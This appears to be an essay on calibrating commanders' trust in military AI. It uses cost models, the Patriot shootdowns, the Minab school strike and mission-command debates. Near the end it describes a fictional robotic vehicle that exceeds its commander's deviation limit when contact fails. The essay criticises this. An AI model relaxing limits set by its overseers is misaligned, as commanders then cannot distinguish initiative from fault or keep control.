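Distrust can make people resentful or lead them to hide their errors, but it doesn't affect software this way. CSET's *Building Trust in Human Machine Teams* describes the risks that remain. Too little trust in capable technology leaves it unused, while too much trust in limited or untested technology can lead to accidents, friendly fire and unintended harm to civilians.

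*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) cites a survey in which 82 per cent of Americans were at least as wary of AI as they were excited about it. Such general wariness can't be well calibrated, because it applies equally to good systems and bad ones. If a staff brings it to work, the harm will come mainly from underusing its best software.

Fluent software can encourage excessive trust by seeming like a colleague. Perry distinguishes trust based on judgements of someone's competence, reliability and integrity from trust based on emotional bonds. He thinks users form such bonds with machines only when they wrongly treat them as human. Emotional bonds respond slowly to evidence, which makes them a poor basis for trust when someone is approving targets.

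Heavy dependence on a machine can also leave people less able to manage without it. Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues' view that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because its users then stop looking for errors. He adds that cognitive skills may decay until they are hard to regain. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, fear that commanders could lose what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a whole situation at a glance. They argue that this ability develops through practice and that automation bias replaces judgement with deference. They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and nobody notices what those models miss.

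Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, call the loss of practical judgement through repeated deference to machines "moral deskilling". They think it can happen even when the machine's answers are better than the humans' would have been. They also think that people who routinely ignore useful tools may lack prudence, so they aren't recommending distrust. They argue from Clausewitz and Aristotle, and don't show how fast a staff's judgement would decline. But the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require absolute trust, because any staff that hands over a task gets less practice at it. A staff that checks the machine's work, and sometimes does the task by hand, will probably keep more of the skill.

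### A worked example

Suppose a machine recommends targets and is right with probability *p*. Acting on a wrong recommendation carries a penalty of 100. Working without the machine carries a penalty of 20, because the staff are slower and miss more. Checking a recommendation adds a penalty of 2 and catches 80 per cent of errors. When a check catches an error, the commander works without the machine. These penalties are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

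A commander who acts unchecked pays only for errors, so the expected cost is

100(1 − *p*).

A commander who checks always pays 2. If the recommendation is wrong, there is a 0.8 chance of catching the error and paying 20, and a 0.2 chance of missing it and paying 100. Since 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36, the expected cost is

2 + 36(1 − *p*).

Doing without the machine costs 20 whatever *p* is.

| *p* | Act unchecked | Check | Do without | Cheapest |
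|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60 | 23.6 | 20 | Do without |
| 0.50 | 50 | 20 | 20 | Check or do without |
| 0.70 | 30 | 12.8 | 20 | Check |
| 0.90 | 10 | 5.6 | 20 | Check |
| 0.97 | 3 | 3.08 | 20 | Act unchecked, just |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.36 | 20 | Act unchecked |

Checking gives the lowest expected loss when *p*, the probability that the machine is right, is between 0.5 and about 0.97. Without a check, the machine would be worth using only if it were right more than 80 per cent of the time, so an easy check makes even a mediocre machine useful. At *p* = 0.9, a commander who acts on 100 recommendations without checking them can expect to act on ten wrong ones, compared with two if they are checked.

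Higher stakes change the best choice even if the machine is just as reliable. If an error means a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss at *p* = 0.9 is 100 if the commander uses the machine's output unchecked, 23.6 if the commander checks it, and 20 without the machine. The commander should then decide without the machine. Checking gives the lowest expected loss only when *p* exceeds about 0.92.

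A check is also worth little without a good alternative to the machine, which depends partly on the staff's own skill. Suppose the staff have lost so much practice that doing without the machine leads to a loss of 75. At *p* = 0.9, checking then has an expected loss of 10, the same as acting unchecked, because catching an error reduces the loss only slightly.

The quality of the checker matters even more. If automation bias leads the checker to catch only 20 per cent of errors, the expected cost of checking at *p* = 0.9 rises to 10.4, slightly worse than not checking. The check is worthwhile only if it catches at least a quarter of the errors. Balis and O'Neill argue in the RUSI paper that more human oversight of the technology won't prevent people from misusing it, even by accident. In this example, a weak human check reduces bad strikes from 100 to 80 in every 1,000 recommendations, which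 is too little to justify the effort.

The same formula shows how the danger that Zerilli and colleagues describe could arise. Suppose engineers improve the machine from *p* = 0.9 to 0.95, and the staff relax so much that their checks catch 20 per cent of errors instead of 80. The expected cost rises from 5.6 to 6.2. Bad strikes double, from 20 to 40 in every 1,000 recommendations, although the machine makes half as many errors.

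### Acting without a check

At *p* = 0.99, acting on a recommendation without checking it has the lowest expected loss, so a prudent commander and a commander with absolute trust would both do so. Suppose that after 100 recommendations the enemy starts putting antennas on empty buildings, and *p* falls to 0.7. A prudent commander who learned of the change would start checking again, while a commander with absolute trust would still act without checking.

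However, a prudent commander must be able to learn of the change. Balis, whom QinetiQ quotes, calls trust "rarely absolute", and few officers would say that nothing could shake their trust in software. But an officer who never checks the software's output or reads the damage reports will act as if their trust were absolute. Whether trust is absolute therefore depends partly on how headquarters handles bad news.

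Checking one recommendation in ten can reveal that the enemy has adapted, and at *p* = 0.99 it adds only about 0.14 to the average cost. About one check in 125 will find an error before the enemy adapts, and about one in four will afterwards, so the first failed check should come roughly forty recommendations after the change. A failed check is good evidence that the enemy has adapted, because it is thirty times as likely afterwards as before.

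| Policy | Expected cost of 100 recommendations at *p* = 0.99 and 100 at *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Never use the machine | 4,000 |
| Always act unchecked | 3,100 |
| Act unchecked, then check after noticing the change (40 recommendations late) | about 2,070 |
| Check every time | 1,516 |

The third row leaves out the small effect of the occasional checks. Checking every time does best here because it works as soon as the enemy adapts and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the change. A commander who expects the enemy to adapt therefore has a good reason to keep checking a machine, even if it seems too reliable to need it.

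### When nobody knows how reliable the machine is

The example treats *p* as known, but in war nobody knows it. A track record provides only an estimate, which the enemy can quickly make out of date.

For a single decision, though, the commander needs only a rough average value of *p*. Expected losses change linearly with *p*, so a commander who thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1 should act as if it were 0.9. After thirty clean trials, the expected failure rate is 1 in 32, and at that rate checking and acting unchecked happen to have the same expected loss.

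A commander who doesn't trust even the average can compare the choices by how far the loss from each could exceed the smallest loss available. If *p* is between 0.5 and 1, that excess is at most 2 for checking, 20 for doing without the machine and 30 for acting unchecked. If *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, the maximums are 18, 20 and 80 respectively. Not knowing *p* is therefore mostly a reason to check. These figures still assume that the check catches 80 per cent of errors, and the commander may know as little about that rate as about *p*.

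For the plans that worry Pfaff, *p* hardly means anything, because nobody can count the machine's errors even afterwards. The commander can still limit the loss from a mistake by keeping a reserve. If a reserve cuts that loss from 100 to 50, acting on the machine's output unchecked is better than doing without the machine whenever *p* is above 0.6, instead of 0.8. Keeping a reserve requires no track record, and it follows the Army's advice against gambling. It helps less with the two-storey building, because no reserve can undo a strike on a family home.

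### When there is no time to check

At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If an army buys a machine because it produces an answer in seconds, a five-minute check could cancel most of its speed advantage.

There is often time to check a machine's plan. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, the software was about 18 minutes faster than the human planners, so a headquarters that spent ten minutes checking the software's plan would still finish about eight minutes sooner than one that planned by hand. However, an enemy that used similar software without checking its plans could finish sooner still.

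The cost example can show how much delay is acceptable. Suppose *p* is 0.9, some real targets escape while the staff are checking, and an escape leaves the commander no better off than without the machine. Checking is still better than acting unchecked as long as fewer than about a quarter of the real targets escape. The same limit applies to the share of good advice that a check wrongly rejects.

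When a missile is seconds away, the operator has no time to check the system's output and must either rely on it or do without it. People therefore have to exercise prudence earlier, when they test the system, limit what it may fire at and where, and decide when to switch it to automatic. Perry notes that many commanders prefer a quick 80 per cent solution to a perfect one that arrives too late, but adds that making a flawed decision instantly doesn't make it less flawed. The speed objection is a good argument against requiring a person to check every output, but prudent trust doesn't require such checks.

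### Whether checking amounts to distrust

Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a sign that the trustor isn't taking a risk. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) similarly treats trust as a way to save the work of monitoring, and says that if we trust others completely, "we don't need to look at all". "Prudent trust" could therefore be a polite name for distrust. Philosophers haven't settled the question, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes that they understand the relation between trust and monitoring differently.

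*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, however, treats complete trust as one end of a scale. An agent keeps checking on others when it is not obvious whether they keep their promises. On this view, a commander who checks one in ten of a system's recommendations trusts it more than one who checks them all, and both trust it more than one who leaves it switched off.

A commander who checks still has to trust the system to some extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats vulnerability as a condition of trust. At *p* = 0.9, there is a 2 per cent chance that the recommendation is wrong and the check misses it. At the two-storey building, that error could kill a family, and a commander who approves the strike accepts that risk. Pfaff compares trust in a human-machine headquarters to trust in one's own senses, and people who trust their eyes still look twice before crossing a road.

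The objection that checking undermines trust has more force with people than with machines. Baier compared trust to a plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots. An intelligence officer who learns that the commander has been secretly calling others to confirm his reports may well feel insulted, and may become less willing to volunteer doubts. Checks that apply to everyone do less harm because nobody is singled out. If a second analyst reviews every strike recommendation, no officer has much reason to take the review personally.

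### Whether "prudent" says anything

Advice to trust machines prudently is of little use if "prudent" just means trusting them the right amount. Nobody recommends imprudent trust, and the advice leaves open how much trust is right.

The definition still rules out a standing order to accept a system's output without review, and trusting a system to predict the enemy's plans because it is good at finding tanks. A commander can also apply the definition before the outcome is known, by writing down what the system is for, what evidence supports using it, how the staff will check it and what result would change the decision. This is useful because almost any trust looks imprudent after a disaster. If a well-tested and properly checked system leads to a strike on a family home, the outcome alone doesn't show that the commander was imprudent to trust it.

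The definition can't supply the numbers. Ringquist and Thompson follow Aristotle in treating virtue as a mean between extremes, which practical wisdom finds in each case. They don't think anyone can reduce this wisdom to rules, because nobody can specify in advance everything that will matter. This is a fair description of good judgement, but it gives a superior officer little help in deciding whether a particular commander has it.

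Duenser and Douglas describe a more calculating approach, in which consequentialist ethics justifies trust if its benefits outweigh the potential harm from betrayal. The cost example works in roughly this way, and it gives a definite answer only after someone has decided how much harm to assign to an error. At *p* = 0.9, a commander who sets the harm of hitting a family home at 100 should check the machine's advice, while one who sets it at 1,000 should do without the machine. Both can meet every condition of prudent trust, and further tests of the machine won't settle the matter, because they disagree about how much weight to give the people in the building.

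## Applying prudent trust in command

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the strike on an Iranian school in 2026, people acted on labels that better evidence would have corrected. NASA may have made the opposite mistake by seldom letting its early Mars rovers drive themselves.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles fired on a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery, and the crew trusted the label.

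The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's electronic identification system and got no reply, which could mean either an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter. Crews had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent more training time on generic threats than on false alarms.

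The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting is a poor general rule, because a real missile could have killed the crew. Asking another unit would have been safer, but the battery was working alone while its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The proportionate check was therefore up to commanders, who days earlier could have required a working link to the wider air picture before letting a battery fire on such a label, or narrowed the label to weapons that Iraq was likely to have.

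They also had reason to expect false alarms. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the war and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms, more than four for every missile it engaged.

Ten days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how a false track looked like an approaching ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Nobody had ordered the battery to engage, but it was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people involved misjudged both what the machine had detected and what it would do, though confirming its mode before giving the order would have taken seconds.

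### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to an Iranian naval base. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts run from about 150 to more than 180. The attackers struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combines data, identifies high-priority targets and helps choose weapons for them.

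Planners seem to have trusted an old database entry that listed the site as military, although better evidence was freely available. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the complex had gained separate entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.

Press reports agree about the outdated intelligence but differ on the role of AI. In March, officials thought a common kind of wartime human error was more likely than new technology to be the cause, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer. In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's findings for a newsletter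 openly hostile to the administration. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database. Maven had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and some staff at CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school.

CNN's sources describe a different failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". Staff may have relied on a warning that never came, overridden one that did, or done both, since the platform could have alerted them that a file was old without alerting them that the building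 now had a playground.

Palantir disputes that its software was to blame. It told Bloomberg that there was no evidence of this and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-reviews intelligence and flags inaccuracies people missed. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The addition shows that the function was feasible, but a company can add a safeguard after an accident it did not cause.

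The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November 2026, and most of what is known about its inquiry comes from unnamed officials and Congress. NPR reported in March, in an article on Michigan Public (2026), that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. A general from outside CENTCOM then took over the investigation. According to CNN's reporting in Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and CENTCOM has held it since. KEYT reports that an official told CNN the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that AI's role remains unresolved. A headline saying that the Pentagon "blames AI" therefore overstates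 the case, since even in Bloomberg's account reliance on AI was one cause among several.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A rough calculation supports this. If comparing a database entry with a recent image takes ten minutes, twenty analysts could check 1,000 entries in a little over eight hours, and would have reached Minab sooner by starting with the oldest entries. The attackers chose the campaign's opening date, so the checks would have required only a modest delay.

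### NASA's early Mars rovers

The rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in 2004 with software that could find a way round rocks without instructions from Earth. Opportunity drove about 45 kilometres in 14 years. Vandi Verma and colleagues reported in a 2023 *Science Robotics* article on the later rover Perseverance that Opportunity used this software to assess only 2.4 kilometres of its route, which is about 5 per cent. Perseverance used its own navigation software to assess 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Martian year.

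Distrust is only part of the explanation, and perhaps the smaller part. Opportunity's slow processor forced the rover to stop and compute before each short step, so it covered ground several times faster when drivers on Earth planned the route. Perseverance has much better hardware. Caution was also reasonable because nobody could go to Mars and free a stuck rover.

However, human planning carried the same risk. In 2005 Opportunity spent about five weeks stuck in a sand ripple after a drive planned by people on Earth. Its wheels kept turning while the rover barely moved, and the plan included no check for slipping. A proportionate approach would have been to let the software drive beyond the ground operators could see, with automatic stops for excessive tilt or slip, and to compare its choices with the pictures the rover sent back. Each good drive would then have justified a slightly longer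 one. Too little trust is hard to notice here because nobody investigates why a rover didn't drive farther.

### Limiting tasks and training on failures

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) calls for a clear scope for each decision-support system, thorough training for its users, and active measures against biased data and automation bias. Staff can use the scope to see which tasks the system was tested on and, just as usefully, which tasks it does not do. If some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence while its maker considered that someone else's job, a line in the scope could have shown them that nobody was doing it.

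Performance can vary enough to make such limits worthwhile. Air Force Times reports Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Since the overall figure includes those conditions, Maven must have done better than 60 per cent in good ones. A commander could have used it on clear days and sent the murky images to analysts, although the analysts' 84 per cent is also an overall figure and they may have struggled in fog too. These figures come from a 2024 report and describe older software. No one seems to have tested whether such limits help by comparing units that work under them with units that don't.

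Training on failures is meant to teach operators when a system goes wrong. Wood wants the people who will use a system in the field to be present while engineers train it, to see the data and the mistakes, and to try to trick or break it. *Meaningful Human Command* also calls for realistic practice in which commanders discover a machine's limits. The Patriot crews had received little of this kind of training.

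Some experimental evidence supports exposing people to an aid's failures during training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met failures of the aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than the others. The training did not completely prevent over-reliance on the aid, and the laboratory study was small. The low rate of automation bias among West Point cadets is also encouraging, but no one has shown that training caused it.

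Failures simulated in training also have to resemble failures in war. A crew that has practised only with obvious faults may expect all faults to be obvious. The most useful exercise for a targeting staff would probably include a plausible, complete and neatly formatted file that identifies a building as a barracks ten years after it stopped being one.

### Showing uncertainty

A display that shows how uncertain a system's output is, and how old its information is, lets the staff focus its checks where doubt is greatest. In a fictional example in *Meaningful Human Command*, a robotic vehicle offers its commander three routes with estimates of journey time, detection risk and the chance of a breakdown. Such displays can raise trust, as they did in a drone experiment by Kox and colleagues, so the figures have to be accurate.

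An image's date is easier to get right than a confidence score because nobody has to estimate it. But if CNN's sources are correct, people in the Minab case had such a warning and ignored it. A stronger measure would stop an old entry from going forward until someone attaches a recent image or signs a waiver. The waiver allows for urgent cases, and a named officer will think harder about signing it than about closing a pop-up window.

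Software can do part of the check. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing entries with public services such as Google Maps and passing anomalies to people. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 entries are really civilian sites. The software catches 9 of them, misses one, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. Staff then have about 59 flags to review. At ten minutes each, this takes about ten hours, compared with 167 hours for checking all 1,000 entries. About five flags in six are false, so tired staff could easily start dismissing them all. Someone should occasionally plant a known error to see whether they catch it.

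An enemy can also manipulate the comparison by marking a headquarters as a clinic on a public map, so the flag should trigger a review but not decide its outcome.

### Recording incidents

A single headquarters sees too few failures to estimate how often a system fails. If every unit that runs the same software reports its failures and near misses, a fault that looks like bad luck in one brigade may turn out to be a pattern across ten. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. Lewis has found that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and he expects AI that merely copies existing military tasks to speed up such errors.

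Public records are too incomplete to show how often military AI fails. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm involving AI, lists the Minab strike, with a note that Maven reportedly incorporated Anthropic's Claude. But journalists hear mainly about disasters, and near misses are more numerous and almost as instructive. Maven supported nearly all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus. The error rate can't be calculated from the Minab strike alone, because nobody has published how many of the other strikes hit the wrong target.

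Minab also shows that the search for blame can delay learning. An official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual third phase of assessment and that the two could not run at the same time. Nine months later, units that use the same databases still had no published findings to learn from, though they may have received classified ones. After an aircraft crash, the US Air Force runs a confidential safety investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent another crash, separately from the legal one. Militaries could handle targeting errors the same way.

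The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause would stop a fault from repeating while people look for it, but it would also give the enemy a reason to stage or exaggerate incidents. A narrower rule would suspend only the function in doubt, such as nominating targets from entries without a recent image, and leave the rest of the system running.

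Recording also makes it possible to test broader promises about AI. Palantir now emphasises civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Civilian harm there increased after the US introduced AI to its targeting. The timing alone can't show that AI caused the increase, but anyone who expects the technology to protect civilians has to explain why no such benefit appeared in Somalia.

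### Changing the headquarters

Checks need people with the time and standing to carry them out. In Bloomberg's account, which Erfan summarises, the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Ten people could have divided 1,000 targets into a hundred each, but one person could at best have checked a sample.

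Such a team assigns someone to look for reasons not to strike. Intelligence staffs are good at finding targets, and their superiors reward them for it, so they have little incentive to look for signs of civilian use, such as a playground. The team needs access to every relevant database, including the one containing an analyst's note from 2019, and a way to stop a strike without first persuading the people who proposed it. It is uncertain whether the full team would have saved the school, because the workload on the opening day might have overwhelmed even ten people. But cutting a safeguard while the number of strikes rises is hard to reconcile with any version of prudent trust.

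Buying software is part of the structure too. Lewis says that armed forces rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. Palantir's addition of such a feature after Minab fits his complaint, since the company could apparently build it once there was demand.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. No review team can solve this problem. If a headquarters measures success by targets struck per day, every check seems to reduce its success. A commander who wants staff to check must also count the bad strikes they prevent, even though prevented strikes leave no physical evidence.

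### Whether mission command can include machines

A headquarters treats a machine rather like a junior officer when it limits the machine's task, studies its failures and gives it more freedom as it performs well. On one view, a machine can therefore become a trusted partner under the same principles as people. Perry wants officers to judge a language model much as they would a lieutenant. *Meaningful Human Command*, an April 2026 paper by Hepworth and three colleagues, quotes a 2021 study by Neads and others that describes the existing culture of mission command as "the gateway to future models" of command with autonomous systems.

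Hepworth and colleagues accept most of this but exclude mutual trust. They start from a problem with "meaningful human control", the idea that a person should be able to oversee a weapon and intervene at any time. Intervening requires a live radio link, which an enemy can jam, and slows the machine to human speed. They instead propose meaningful human *command*, in which the commander sets the purpose and limits in advance, the machine decides how to act within them, and the commander remains responsible. They then revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles can apply to machines.

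| Principle of mission command | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Yes |
| Mission orders | Depends on context | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Yes, within limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The four upgrades are based partly on recent progress in AI and partly on a fictional story by Hepworth and colleagues, in which a robotic vehicle takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. The story illustrates the idea well, but the vehicle's success is invented and so is not evidence that a real one would succeed.

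The commander has told the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. It first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree forces a detour of another 7 per cent, and its request for guidance doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once the request arrives. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as disciplined initiative, and a good lieutenant would probably have done the same. But if limits make it safe to delegate to a machine, it is worrying when the machine relaxes them, even for a good reason, because a distant commander can't tell this from a fault. The commander could remove most of the difficulty by saying in the order what the vehicle should do if it loses contact.

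Whether a machine can accept risk is also doubtful. It can calculate the chance of an ambush, perhaps better than a person can, but it has nothing to lose. In the story, the commander accepts a risk that the wounded soldier bears.

A machine can't trust its commander in return, which matters less for carrying out orders than for questioning them. A lieutenant who expects the commander's support can say that an order is a mistake. Software can warn of a problem, as the alerts that CNN's sources describe apparently did, but it can't press the point with a commander who ignores the warning. A headquarters that puts machines in subordinate roles therefore needs a rule about who must respond to their warnings.

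In practice, the two sides largely agree on how much to delegate but disagree more about how the word "partner" affects the people involved. The word is harmless if it encourages a staff to brief a machine carefully and pay attention to its reports, but very harmful if it lets an officer share the blame for a strike with a program, which cannot be held responsible.

### Humans as handlers

Wood proposes that soldiers work with opaque AI systems as handlers work with combat assault dogs, a relationship that falls between using a tool and working with a colleague. Nobody can see into a dog's mind, and even a well-trained dog may disobey. A handler manages this through long familiarity with the dog, learning to sense when it is about to misbehave. Training also affects how an animal carries out an order. A hunting retriever told to fetch something will bolt for it, while a guide dog will first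 keep its owner safe. Two targeting systems given the same instruction could differ in the same way, and a handler who had watched their training would know about the difference.

Wood thinks such familiarity matters more than transparency. He gives the example of a pet's owner, who may trust the animal more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why it behaves as it does. But he concedes in a note that familiar owners are not always as successful at predicting behaviour, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. This partly undermines the comparison, because an owner who trusts a dog more but predicts its behaviour less well should not be the one to decide when to let it off the leash.

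He acknowledges that the analogy between dogs and software is imperfect. Networked software can repeat an error across many weapons at once, whereas a frightened dog bites one person. Dogs make mistakes from fear or frenzy, usually in a particular situation, while software fails because of programming errors, jamming or poisoned data, and one mistake may point to a wider fault. The handler therefore has to watch for different signs, and there may be none, because a program can display a wrong target in the same font and colour as a right one. Familiarity with software also goes out of date faster, since an overnight update can change how it behaves, while a dog changes little from one day to the next.

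Soldiers' attachment to machines is another difficulty. Wood cites a 2009 report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, and of another who brought a broken one called Scooby-Doo to the repair shop in tears. Armies buy such robots partly to spare people risks like the one the first soldier took. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its training, and suggest that soldiers might start to treat it as the platoon's working dog. Wood proposes pairing handlers with a program that can move between vehicles, so that they keep their "partner" when a vehicle is lost. This might work, but soldiers may still become attached to the vehicle itself, as they have to vehicles with no program in them.

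Wood's proposal is strongest on responsibility. A dog handler answers for what the dog does, because judging when to release it is the core of the job. Likewise, every AI system would have a named handler who answers for its actions, and so has a reason as well as a duty to doubt it. An officer could order the handler to carry out a task with the system, but the handler would have to decide whether using it there was lawful, and halt the strike if it wasn't. Handlers would also help investigate failures and have a say in retraining.

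The arrangement is fair only if the handler has real control. At Minab, one agency kept the database, a company supplied the software, an analyst's correction sat in a separate system, and commanders set the pace. A handler with a minute or two per target could not have fixed any of this, and holding that person responsible would mostly have protected everyone else from blame. To have real control, the handler would need the right to refuse, enough time to use it, and notice of every change to the software and data. Even then, the commander who decides how many targets to strike in a day would share the responsibility, as would an officer who ordered twenty dogs released into a crowded street.
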